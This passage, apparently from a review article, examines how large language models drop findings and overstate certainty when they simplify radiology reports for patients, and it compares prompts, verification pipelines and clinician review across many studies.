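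The test also used only impressions, so it didn't cover the findings section, where many of the small words appear. Each model summarized each text only once per prompt, and, as in the Munich study, another run might have kept a word that this one dropped.

### Newer models and certainty

The Stanford team ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025, and both now have successors. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested several newer models on certainty alone. They took 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports, at least half of them with a hedge or similar marker, and asked the models to paraphrase them:

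| Model | Certainty changed | Certainty increased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 17.4% |

Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty more often than its smaller version did. When Belem and colleagues asked for patient-friendly versions instead of paraphrases, they used five smaller or older models, which changed the certainty of 12.5% to 26.8% of the sentences. Across both tasks, four of the five made sentences more certain more often than less certain, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite.

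This study also used an LLM as judge, but checked it more convincingly. The judge compared two unlabelled sentences, in both orders, and chose the more certain one. On 240 pairs, its choices had a correlation of 0.47 with the average opinion of 129 people, compared with 0.34 for a typical member of the group. However, the pairs came from paraphrases and science news, not from sentences rewritten for patients.

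*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) reports much worse results. The researchers marked 9,184 certainty phrases in 1,200 hospital documents, a third of them sections of radiology reports, and had three models rewrite the documents for patients. When a rewrite kept the medical term, it kept the original level of certainty in only 34–39% of cases and stated the finding as definite in 43–45%. Some of this may come from the method, which was to search for each medical term and its recognised equivalents. A good plain-language version can describe a condition or a doubt in words that such a search misses. The models do seem able to recognise doubt, even though they often fail to keep it in a rewrite. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three, was shown a single phrase and asked how much certainty it expressed, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time.

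The lowest figures come from longer texts. When Belem and colleagues had the five smaller or older models rewrite whole findings sections, certainty changed in only 2–5% of the sentences they could match, probably because most sentences in a findings section express no uncertainty. They regard this result as preliminary because they had not checked the matching method against human readers. Even a rate this low could affect many reports. If each sentence had an independent 3% chance of changing, a twenty-sentence report would have a 46% chance of at least one change.

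Repeated rewriting makes overstated certainty more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences when it paraphrased them once, and of 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times. Patients do much the same thing when they paste a portal's explanation into a chatbot and then ask for an even simpler version.

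## Prompts: listing what to keep, stating goals and setting a reading level

The simplest way to stop an LLM from dropping a nodule's size or the word "suspicious" is to ask for these details in the prompt. Some researchers list the facts the rewrite must contain, or attach examples of good rewrites. Others set a reading level, give the model a role, or tell it to leave nothing out. Lyu and colleagues, who found 4.8 missing facts per rewrite with a one-sentence prompt, give the most detailed account of the effect of listing facts.

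### A list of facts to keep

Once they knew what ChatGPT tended to lose, they wrote a new prompt that fixed the content of each paragraph:

| Paragraph | Required content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason for the screening, its date, the protocol, the patient's background and the date of the earlier scan |
| 2 | Number of nodules, the exact position and size of each, and findings for the lungs, heart, pleura (the lining of the lungs), coronary artery calcification, lymph node areas and anything else |
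| 3 | Lung-RADS category, recommendation and date of the next scan |
| 4 | Incidental findings, if there are any |

The prompt's instructions for the second paragraph ended with "Please don't leave out any information about findings". Because the prompt both specified what to include and asked for nothing to be left out, it is harder to tell which instruction explains its success.

ChatGPT rewrote the same chest CT report ten more times, and the team checked the same 25 facts. They also tried both prompts on GPT-4, which came out while the work was under way. Each row adds up to 250 marks:

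| Model and prompt | Fully conveyed | Partly conveyed | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain | 138 (55.2%) | 62 | 48 | 2 |
| ChatGPT, improved | 193 (77.2%) | 34 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4, plain | 184 (73.6%) | 46 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4, improved | 242 (96.8%) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Adding the list to the prompt gained 55 marks with ChatGPT and 58 with GPT-4, so it still helped with the better model. Switching from ChatGPT to GPT-4 with the plain prompt gained 46. GPT-4 did not follow the format perfectly. One rewrite put the incidental finding, a chronic lung disease, in the third paragraph instead of the fourth, which did the patient no harm.

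### Which facts the list rescued

The ChatGPT totals hide large differences between facts. These are the ones that changed most, along with two that the patient or doctor would especially want to keep:

| Fact | Named in the improved prompt? | Kept in full, plain (of 10) | Kept in full, improved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the scan | Yes | 2 | 10 |
| Date of the earlier scan | Yes | 2 | 10 |
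| Smoking history | As "patient background" | 4 | 10 |
| First nodule | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| Second nodule | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| Third, fourth and fifth nodules (each) | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| Largest nodule, repeated in the conclusion | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| Emphysema with thickened airway walls | Only as "lungs" | 2 | 7 |
| Minor hardening of the aorta | Only as "other findings" | 1 | 8 |
| No new nodules | No | 1 | 4 |
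| No contrast used | No | 6 | 3 |
| No pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Only as "pleura" | 10 | 8 |
| Lung-RADS category | Yes | 10 | 8 |

Across all 25 facts, the improved prompt gained 64 marks and lost nine. Of the 64 gained, 48 were for the dates, the smoking history and the nodules, which are requested directly in the prompt.

The prompt asked for the position and size of every nodule, but for each of the last three nodules, seven rewrites in ten still lacked some of this information. The first nodule may have been described more completely because it was the largest and the report's conclusion mentioned it again. GPT-4 followed the instruction much more closely. Its ten rewrites had only eight incomplete or missing facts in total, so at least 42 of the 50 nodule descriptions must have been complete.

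The number of rewrites that included "without contrast" fell from six to three, but with ten runs per prompt, a difference that large turns up by chance more than a third of the time. The fall is therefore weak evidence that a list pushes out whatever isn't on it. The results for the aorta are evidence against that idea, since the prompt never mentions it, yet eight rewrites included it, compared with one before. Either the words "other findings" or the request to leave nothing out may have helped.

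Six of the marks gained are doubtful because the answer key for smoking history wrongly gave 30 pack-years as 30 packs a year. All ten rewrites scored "fully conveyed" on this item. If they repeated the mistake, the improved prompt produced ten false statements that were marked correct.

The list also didn't help much with the facts that mattered most to this patient. Every rewrite from the plain prompt already included the instruction to return in twelve months. The most lenient count used earlier excludes the facts a radiologist might most easily forgive losing. By that count, the plain prompt left two omissions in ten rewrites and the improved prompt left five, all of them normal results. The difference could be chance, but the count shows that the improvement was mostly in detail. That detail would still be useful to a patient taking the text to a new doctor.

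The list also has gaps that would matter for the woman in the invented screening report. It covers her nodule's size and position, its category and the date of her next scan, but not whether the nodule is new or how sure the radiologist is. A rewrite could meet every requirement and still leave out "new", "probably benign" and "likely a cyst".

### Rewording the request and merging the results

Lyu and colleagues tried five other prompts on the same report. Three repeated the plain request but added that the patient had a high school, undergraduate or graduate education. ChatGPT wrote the fourth when the team asked it for the best version of the plain prompt. The fifth came from PromptPerfect, a website that generates prompts. It was much longer and included the instruction to "avoid oversimplifying or leaving out important details".

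All five prompts performed about as well as the plain prompt and far worse than the one that listed what to keep. ChatGPT's own version did slightly better than the other four. The fifth is the most direct evidence that a warning doesn't help, but it doesn't test the warning alone, because the same prompt asked for a "concise summary of the key findings". That instruction justifies leaving out a 3 mm nodule. The word "important" also leaves the choice of findings to the model, which was the original problem.

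The team then tried to recover lost facts by having ChatGPT merge five randomly chosen rewrites into one, ten times for each prompt. With the plain prompt, the number of facts fully conveyed rose from 138 to 154 of 250, mostly through details of the scan and the smoking history. With the improved prompt, it fell from 193 to 182, because this extra round of rewriting made the descriptions of the nodules vaguer and dropped minor findings such as those about the aorta. Merging can only restore a fact that at least one version contains, and only two of the ten plain-prompt rewrites gave the size and position of any nodule, both times only the largest.

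All these results come from a single report. The team wrote the list after seeing what the chatbot had left out of that report, then tested it on the same report, so the improvement is probably larger than it would be on new ones. Lung screening also suits a list unusually well, because the reports follow a standard format and most patients have the same question. A knee MRI would need a different list, and a hospital would have to write and maintain one for each kind of scan.

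### Examples instead of a list

*Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* used example rewrites instead of a list of what to keep. Its plain prompt was the same sentence that Lyu's team had used. The enhanced prompt added five rewrites, picked at random from the 36 in which the spine surgeon had found no errors. Among the 57 reports the researchers retested, nearly all the major omissions disappeared, as described earlier, and rewrites with a minor omission fell from 19 to two. The examples did less for accuracy. Rewrites with a major inaccuracy fell from six to two, which could be chance.

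One failure under the plain prompt suggests why examples help. The radiologist had described the lower spine level by level, reporting moderate narrowing of the spinal canal between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae and no significant narrowing elsewhere. GPT-4 merged five levels into one sentence about bulging discs and "various degrees of narrowing". A patient could not tell where the problem was, and the sentence also attributed a bulging disc and narrowing to a level that had neither. An example that goes through the spine one level at a time shows the model how much detail to keep, so the prompt doesn't have to list the levels.

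Six omissions remained. Three rewrites left out the level of the narrowing, two left out earlier spine surgery, and one left out metal hardware in the patient's back. All three kinds of fact could have been listed in one line of the prompt, so combining a list with examples seems worth trying.

The researchers had set the chatbot's randomness to its minimum, so the better results in the second round were probably not due to chance. But they did not run the enhanced prompt on the 36 reports that had gone well the first time, so nobody knows whether it would have introduced new errors in those reports.

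An example on the wrong subject can make things worse. Mishra, Sarraju and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Prompts to Simplify Cardiovascular Disease Information*, put 25 questions about preventing heart disease to GPT-4, three times each. Two cardiologists counted a question as complete only if all three answers covered everything on their checklist:

| Prompt | Complete questions | Median reading grade |
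|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 20 of 25 | 13.4 |
| With a request for plain language | 8 of 25 | 9.7 |
| With a simplified passage on an unrelated subject | 8 of 25 | 3.8 |
| With a request for plain language and key points to cover | 25 of 25 | 8.0 |

The unrelated passage led GPT-4 to write very simply but didn't show it what a complete answer should contain. Naming the key points in the prompt restored all the missing content, and the text was still easier to read than what the plain-language request alone had produced. One question was what a coronary calcium score of zero on a heart CT means. GPT-4 answered it completely when given only the question, incompletely all three times when asked for plain language, and completely again when the prompt named the points to cover.

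Mishra and colleagues call this method "rubric prompting", which suggests that the prompt contained much the same points as the marking checklist. If so, the perfect score shows that GPT-4 includes the points listed in its prompt, but it doesn't show that the answers had everything a patient needed. Answering a general question also differs from rewriting a report, where the source already contains the facts.

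Relevant examples don't guarantee completeness either. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* included them in prompts for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to simplify older patients' medical reports. Patient representatives preferred the model's versions to those written by professionals, but both expert raters found the professionals' versions more complete.

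### Choosing a prompt by reading level

Rads-Lit is a website where patients can paste in a radiology finding and get a simpler version. Its developers wanted to spare patients from having to write a good prompt. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* describes how they tested 79 prompts. They began with single verbs such as "Explain" and "Simplify", then added reading grades, and finally a role for the model or the user. At each stage they kept the prompts whose output had the lowest average reading grade on a trial set of 25 reports.

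Small changes in wording had large effects on that grade. "Describe this at a 5th grade level" produced text at grade 8.5, but adding "I am a patient" before it raised the grade to 12.3. "Explain at a 5th grade level" produced harder text (12.1) than "Explain at a 9th grade level" (10.3). Some of this variation is probably noise from a small sample, but patients who write their own prompts have little control over how hard the answer will be to read.

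The developers checked accuracy only near the end, when two reviewers read five outputs from each of the five best-scoring prompts. The winning prompt began "You are a health literacy tool" and told the model to interpret the finding at a fifth-grade level. Like the one-sentence prompt that Lee and colleagues used, it set a reading level without specifying what content to keep.

Radiologists then rated the results. They agreed that the text was accurate in 255 of 300 ratings (85%) and included all the relevant details in 249 (83%). In 230 (77%), they would have been comfortable giving it to patients without supervision. The total of 300 doesn't match the article's statement that three radiologists assessed 62 reports, which would make 186 ratings, and the article does not explain the difference. The radiologists did not rate the output of a plain "Simplify" prompt for comparison, so it is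 unclear whether the search improved completeness.

Searching for the prompt that gave the lowest reading grade may have led to more omissions, because deleting a hard phrase can lower the grade. The chosen prompt's answers had a median of 55 words, which would allow about two words per fact for the chest CT report with 25 facts. The developers acknowledge that they relied mainly on reading scores and suggest that a radiologist may still need to review the text.

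### Fixed headings

A template with headings is less specific than a list of facts, but it fits many kinds of scan. In *Enhancing Physician-Patient Communication in Oncology Using GPT-4 Through Simplified Radiology Reports* (2025), Yang, Xiao and colleagues used one for 698 cancer reports from Chinese hospitals. They prompted GPT-4 to use patient-friendly language under five headings: the type of scan, the area examined, the major findings, an explanation of the diagnosis and the recommendations. Three radiologists each gave every rewrite 5 out of 5 for level of detail.

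Because the scores never varied, they can't be used to distinguish a good rewrite from a slightly worse one. Radiologists also reviewed and refined GPT-4's drafts during the study, and it is unclear from the article whether the scores apply to the drafts or the corrected versions. The study did not include a second prompt for comparison.

The word counts are another reason for doubt. Every rewrite had between 930 and 1,100 words, regardless of the original's length. Lung cancer reports more than doubled, from an average of 472 words to 1,022, while bowel cancer reports shrank slightly, from 1,065 to 1,025. The longest bowel report had 1,423 words, so its rewrite must have been at least a fifth shorter. A condensed report can keep everything important, but it is hard to see how a short report and a very long one could both earn full marks for detail when rewritten to the same length. A heading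 such as "Major Findings" also leaves the selection of major findings to the model.

Another option is to keep the radiologist's headings. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* did this for its full-length versions of reports from the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital. Its summary prompt instead asked for important findings, possible diagnoses and next steps, and came with three examples. Across all 60 reports, radiologists gave the full-length versions a median of 4.67 out of 5 for including relevant information and the summaries 4.50, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). These overall scores combine the opposite results for lung and bowel cancer mentioned earlier. The prompts also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the headings.

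Splitting the source text may work better than splitting the output. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts agreed that the text was complete in 55 of 60 ratings when the model rewrote each segment separately, and in 47 of 60 when it received the whole document. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the segmented versions scored slightly lower for correctness. A model may merge or skip fewer findings when it works on shorter passages, but splitting the text may also separate a finding from the comparison or conclusion that explains it.

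### A role, some goals and a warning about marks

The largest comparison of prompts on radiology reports tested general guidance instead of a list. Paschali and colleagues gave each of their six models two prompts. The concise one was a single sentence asking for a patient-friendly summary of the impression. The detailed one gave the model the role of a medical communication specialist and set four goals: explain the terms, highlight what the findings mean for the patient, avoid needless alarm, and be honest but reassuring. It also included a warning that the model would be marked on completeness, conciseness, accuracy and hallucinations.

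The table compares the prompts using odds ratios, where 1 means that the prompts did equally well. A ratio above 1 favours the detailed prompt on the first three measures, while a ratio below 1 favours it on additions.

| Model | Unaltered facts preserved | Certainty preserved | Changes reflected | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
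| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.52 |

On average, the role, the goals and the warning made no significant difference to any of the four measures. They helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, though. After word changes, it preserved the unaltered facts in 75.6% of its summaries with the detailed prompt and 70.3% with the concise one. They made Qwen 3, the smallest model, significantly worse on every measure. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another.

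The average also combines different results for the two kinds of edit. The detailed prompt made summaries somewhat less likely to reflect the team's changes to individual words (odds ratio 0.84), but somewhat more likely to reflect the deletion of whole conclusions (1.17). The prompt's goals may explain the first result. Instructions to be concise and reassuring could lead a model to soften "severe", and the detailed prompt didn't instruct it to keep words for severity, location or certainty.

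Marking errors may explain some of the apparent lack of effect. As explained earlier, GPT-5's judgments of certainty and additions may be unreliable. Random errors in those judgments pull odds ratios towards 1. But the same marking showed large differences between models, so it would probably also have shown a large benefit from the detailed prompt.

### Does naming content work better than urging care?

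These studies suggest that it helps to name the content a rewrite must keep, or to show it in examples, and that telling the model to be careful does little. This is an inference from separate experiments, and no published study seems to have compared the two kinds of instruction on a current model.

The best support for listing what to keep comes from the lung screening list and the heart disease key points, which restored most of the missing content. The warning in the PromptPerfect version and the notice about marking in the Stanford prompt did not. But the lung screening list also asked for completeness, while the two unsuccessful prompts asked the model to be concise. The studies also used different models, source texts and marking methods.

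Other research on telling chatbots to leave nothing out is also inconclusive. *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT* used prompts with the instruction "Do not leave out any information or content", and credits careful prompting with preserving the reports' content. It does not describe any prompts without that instruction, so ChatGPT might have done equally well without it.

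To separate the two effects, a team could give a current model four prompts for the same reports: a plain request, the request with a list, the request with an instruction to be complete, and the request with both. Someone who hadn't seen the list would need to write the answer key. Otherwise the model would get credit for covering the points in the prompt, even if the prompt left out something important.

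The closest test of this kind on a newer model is a small study from the University of California, San Francisco. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Safety of Patient-friendly Complete Radiology Reports* (Serna, Sohn and Yu, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini 20 invented CT and MRI reports with three prompts. The first was "Explain this radiology report to me." The second had eight requirements, including covering every item in the findings and impression, keeping the radiologist's level of confidence, and giving a next step only if the report did. The third, several pages long, told the model to build and check a glossary, preserve the location and certainty of each finding, avoid adjectives that were not in the original, and audit its own text.

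| Result | One line | Eight requirements | Several pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key findings, mean score out of 5 | 4.85 | 4.90 | 4.95 |
| Findings described accurately | 89.2% | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Understandability, mean score out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Reading grade | 8.95 | 7.60 | 7.64 |
| Findings with a clinically significant hallucination | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The longer prompts made the text easier to read, and the longest made it significantly more understandable than the one-line prompt did. The differences in accuracy all favoured the longer prompts but were not significant. With only 20 reports, the study was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. There was also little room for improvement, since only three of the one-line prompt's rewrites fell short of full marks on the key findings, compared with two and one for the longer prompts. A newer model may do well with less instruction,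 or a five-point score from a single radiologist may be too coarse to reflect lost details.

The accuracy figures may not count findings that the model left out, because the radiologist's scale for individual findings applied to those "mentioned within the generated report". The reports contained 99 findings, but none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 99.

A rewrite can omit information even when the prompt names it as something to keep, as a sample from the longest prompt shows. In the original report, the radiologist noted no significant change in the size of an aneurysm, a bulge in the aorta. The rewrite left out this finding and instead gave a size of about 50 mm, which does not appear in the matching section of the original. A patient with a known aneurysm would probably look first for whether it had grown.

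The prompt itself may be part of the problem. Its example report describes a liver lesion as "new" and repeats the word in the impression, but the patient version that o3-mini is meant to imitate omits it both times. Another rule says to remove words such as "harmless" unless the radiologist used them, but its corrected sentence keeps "harmless" even though the original did not contain it. The more rules and examples a prompt contains, the more chances its writers have to make the mistakes they want the model to avoid.

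## Checking the rewrite: separate steps, source links and review by clinicians

The longest prompt in the San Francisco study told the model to audit its own text, and one of the resulting rewrites still left out the fact that an aneurysm had not grown. Developers can instead split the work into steps, so that a separate program or a person inspects what the model wrote. Each step can catch some failures but not others:

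| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts before writing | Details the model would skip while composing | Facts the extraction overlooks |
| Look up definitions | Wrong explanations of medical terms | Missing findings |
| Compare the draft with the fact list | Omissions and changed details | Anything absent from the list |
| Link each plain sentence to its source | Additions | A source sentence that the model misread |
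| Have a clinician read the draft | Any of these failures, in principle | Whatever the clinician overlooks |

### A dropped nodule, caught and missed

Suppose a hospital puts the invented lung-screening report through such a system. The extraction step lists six facts, and the model then writes this draft: "Your heart is a normal size, your lymph nodes are not enlarged and there is no fluid around your lungs. You have a 9 mm spot in your liver, which is likely a cyst. You should have another low-dose CT in six months."

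Every sentence is true, but the nodule is gone, and the woman would probably think the next scan was for her liver. The comparison step now looks for each listed fact in the draft:

| Fact | Complete list | List without the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| New 5 mm nodule, right upper lobe, probably benign | Missing | Not on the list |
| No pleural effusion | Present | Present |
| No enlarged lymph nodes | Present | Present |
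| Heart size normal | Present | Present |
| 9 mm liver spot, likely a cyst | Present | Present |
| Repeat CT in six months | Present | Present |
| Result | 5 of 6, draft sent back | 5 of 5, draft approved |

If the extraction step also misses the nodule, the draft that omits it gets a perfect score. The two mistakes may well occur together when one model does both jobs, because whatever led it to leave the nodule out of the draft could also lead it to miss the nodule during extraction.

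A cruder check avoids this problem. Ordinary software can number the sentences of the original report without judging what matters in them, and the system can require a plain sentence for each number or a stated reason for leaving it out. If the rewrite omitted the nodule, its numbered sentence would be unmatched, even if the fact list had missed it too. But "There is a small spot in your lung" would satisfy this check, despite leaving out the nodule's size and the word "new". The sentence check is therefore better than a fact list at catching missing findings, but worse at catching missing details within them.

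### Recognising terms and looking them up

Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports*, tested two of these steps on 5,000 reports, separately and together. One used a program called a term recogniser to mark body parts, observations, the words that modify them and expressions of uncertainty, then gave the marked terms to the writing model as a guide. The other looked up medical terms on Wikipedia and gave the model the first sentence of each entry.

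These are the results for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small general model. The "supported claims" score checks each claim in the rewrite against the report. The "matching findings" score compares the findings in the rewrite with those in a reference version, so this is the score that should reflect omissions.

| Added to the plain request | Reading grade | Supported claims | Matching findings |
|---|---|---|---|
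| Nothing | 6.6 | 0.32 | 0.892 |
| Recognised terms | 6.4 | 0.41 | 0.894 |
| Wikipedia definitions | 7.1 | 0.17 | 0.889 |
| Both | 9.6 | 0.05 | 0.814 |
| Three example rewrites | 6.3 | 0.40 | 0.906 |

Recognising the terms reduced unsupported claims but barely changed the score for findings. Including three examples in the prompt did about as well without extra software. Evgin and colleagues got their best overall results by training BioBART, a biomedical model, on the task. With that model, term recognition made the text easier to read but slightly lowered both scores.

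On balance, adding the definitions made the rewrites worse. When the team inspected the output, they found that Wikipedia sometimes returned an entry for a word with the same spelling but a different meaning. The team's prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant entries, but some of the material still got into the rewrites. Using both steps together gave even worse results, partly because Wikipedia had no match for many of the longer terms the recogniser picked out.

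Some of the fall in supported claims may be harmless, since even a correct definition of "granuloma" counts as unsupported if the report doesn't contain it. But added definitions can't explain why fewer findings matched when the team combined the two steps. A glossary checked by radiologists would avoid the wrong entries, but the study didn't test one. The study is also weak evidence about full-sized chatbots and long CT reports, because its reports averaged only about 31 words or pieces of words, and another automated system wrote the reference versions.

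RadGPT, a tool from Stanford, explains the concepts in a radiology report one at a time and suggests questions the patient might ask. According to Stanford's *New AI tool helps patients decode their radiology reports* (2025), the team took five concepts from each of 30 reports, and GPT-4 wrote the 150 explanations and 390 pairs of questions and answers. Allegretto writes in *'RadGPT' may help patients understand radiology reports* that one qualified radiologist and four trainees gave the explanations an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. About 5% of the explanations (seven or eight) averaged below 4.

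Explaining terms has an advantage over rewriting because the patient can still see the radiologist's full text. But the ratings apply only to concepts the team selected. If a report contained a sixth finding that needed explaining, leaving it unexplained would not have lowered the score. Sanna Herwald, who led the study, said the explanations were generally safe without changes and that the tool might inform patients directly after more testing.

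### Links back to the radiologist's words

A system can also link each plain sentence to the sentence it came from in the original report. Software can then flag any sentence or number that has no source. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) describes a similar rule for measurements, which sends any value that doesn't match the underlying data to a person for review. Such a rule might have caught the 50 mm that o3-mini gave for the aneurysm, but it can't show that the original measurement was right.

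The best figures on such checks come from radiology paperwork, not patient rewrites. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, had six LLMs complete simulated tasks such as recording a finding and who knew about it. The models had to cite a source for each statement. The team ran 1,638 attempts with three levels of checking, and counted those with at least one serious error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care:

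| Checks before saving | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic system checks only | 19.4% |
| Plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Plus a second LLM as checker | 13.2% |

The fixed rules checked, for example, whether the cited document existed and was current. In one attempt, a model summarizing a CT scan added fluid around the lung, a finding from the previous day's X-ray, and recorded that staff had already passed it on. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another scan. The rules alone produced a reduction that could be due to chance. The LLM checker produced a clearer reduction. It compared each statement with the sources for certainty, timing and contradictions, and looked for omissions at the end.

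Many of the remaining erroneous statements cited a source. For most cases, the team also tested a version with a misleading statement planted in one document, and 58% of the erroneous statements in those versions cited that document. The models had found the passage but misjudged it. A rewrite for a patient could fail in the same way if it said "There is a spot in your liver, which is a cyst" and linked to the correct sentence in the report, which says "likely a cyst".

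Links can help patients too. Alabed and colleagues report that patients want to see the original and simplified reports side by side, and that some products already link to the original. A patient who compares the two versions of a sentence may notice that "likely" is missing from the simplified one. If a finding is omitted, no simplified sentence links to it, so the display would also need to highlight unlinked sentences in the original.

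### The New Delhi pipeline

*Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* describes a tool for bowel cancer reports that relies on prompts and human review instead of automatic comparison. A team at a New Delhi cancer hospital tried five models on 20 reports, then refined the prompts on 80 more, adding instructions to keep qualifying words and avoid treatment advice. In the final version, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses one prompt to write a plain English explanation and another to write one in Hindi.

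Two radiologists, with 16 and 35 years' experience, checked the output for 100 new reports and judged 97 accurate. In one of the other three, the English version wrongly described thickening after surgery as a return of the cancer. In another, both the English and Hindi versions wrongly described a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the disease was progressing. In the third, only the Hindi version mentioned an operation the patient had not had, so a reviewer who read only the English would have missed the error.

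The radiologists approved 92 of the 100 rewrites for release without changes, including at least 31 of the 39 that lacked minor findings. They accepted such gaps to keep the text readable. They also approved a rewrite that left out a few of the places where cancer had spread across the lining of the abdomen, although the article reports that no cancer finding was missing from any rewrite. Approval therefore means that the reviewers found any omissions acceptable, not that the text is complete, and the patient can't see what was left out.

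### What reviewers overlook

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, so doctors who check AI summaries may need ready access to the source text, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Omissions also seem to be more common. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 25 summaries had omissions and two contained invented information.

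No study seems to have measured how many omissions clinicians miss when they approve simplified radiology reports. The nearest evidence comes from proofreading of the original reports:

| Study | Errors caught by radiologists | Errors caught by an LLM | Time per report, radiologist and LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | 80.0–89.3% | 82.7% | 25.1 s (fastest reader) and 3.5 s |
| Shen and colleagues | 51.6–93.8% | 84.4% | 109 s and 92 s |
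| Wang and colleagues | 45–67% | 96% | 56–68 s and 5.8 s |

The figures for Gertz and colleagues, who planted errors in 200 reports, come from *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used planted errors. The lowest scores came from trainees, who caught only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions, while the model caught all of them. An omission could be as small as a missing "no" before "fracture".

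Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used 335 real errors in 300 reports. Their figures probably understate how well the radiologists noticed errors, because the radiologists also had to assign each error to the right one of five categories. Senior radiologists had reviewed all 95,582 reports in the study's main collection as part of their routine work, but 4,431 (4.6%) still contained an error that a careful reader could find from the text alone.

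Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may miss more errors in simplified reports, because most of these reports are sound and reviewers have little reason to expect a fault.

### How long review takes, and whose job it is

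At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, a department issuing 500 reports a day would need about eight to nine hours of a radiologist's time to check them. Simplified reports would probably take longer, because the reviewer has to compare two texts. Correcting a text adds time. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted consultation note, so 500 notes would take more than 37 hours.

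*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found discouraging results for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they sent, and did not consistently save time. Memorial Hermann reports saving nine seconds per draft, which is modest but, given these results, not unusually small.

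The longest delays come from a randomised trial by Berigan and colleagues. According to Naidu and colleagues, 80% of the trial's summaries needed substantial editing, and patients waited a median of about three to four days to receive a summary. Most patients who were going to open the original report had probably done so by then, since patients typically look within hours. The trial used Bard, an early Google chatbot, so drafts from newer chatbots may need less editing. The editors mainly removed speculative or overconfident statements, which a reader can see in the text itself.

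Naidu and colleagues contrast this with observational studies, where fewer than 10% of texts needed professional correction. The difference may be due as much to the reviewers' strictness as to the quality of the drafts.

They still want a clinician to approve every text before the patient sees it, and call supervised use on a hospital's own systems "the only defensible model". The clinician who approves the text would also be liable for it. Yee, in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, quotes the team behind a Munich trial as saying that use requires expert review. Alabed and colleagues also consider human oversight necessary for safety, but warn that the extra work might make it impractical in most radiology departments. None of the 38 studies in their review tested such oversight in routine care.

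It is also unclear who should review the rewrites. Radiologists are best placed to judge whether the text matches the scan, while the doctor who ordered the scan knows what the result means for the patient. Naidu and colleagues assign approval of portal summaries to the reporting radiologist or a governance lead, and approval of translations to a bilingual clinician. The radiologist who wrote the report can spot omissions more easily because they remember what was in it, but this memory fades if the draft arrives hours later in a batch.

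If reviewers have only a few seconds per text, requiring their approval may do more to establish who is responsible than to catch missing facts. Giving them the fact list, with the items missing from the rewrite marked, would probably help more than asking them to be more careful.

### Sending only some rewrites to a person

A compromise is to release most rewrites automatically and send only some to a clinician. A rewrite can be sent because it failed a check, such as by omitting a fact, giving a number without a source or changing the level of certainty. It can also be sent because of something in the original report, such as a possible cancer or a recommendation for another scan. The woman's report recommends a repeat CT, so the second kind of rule would send its rewrite to a clinician even if the extraction step had missed her nodule.

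The original report may also need checking, because a faithful rewrite would pass on any contradiction in it to the patient. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes software that flags CT reports whose findings and impression disagree.

Related work already uses triggers for clinician review. To build a collection of chest X-ray descriptions, *MMRad-22K* (2026) used an LLM to compare reworded text with the original reports, and sent the roughly 2% of cases the LLM flagged to clinicians. This low rate keeps the clinicians' workload small, but it doesn't show how many faulty texts the LLM missed.

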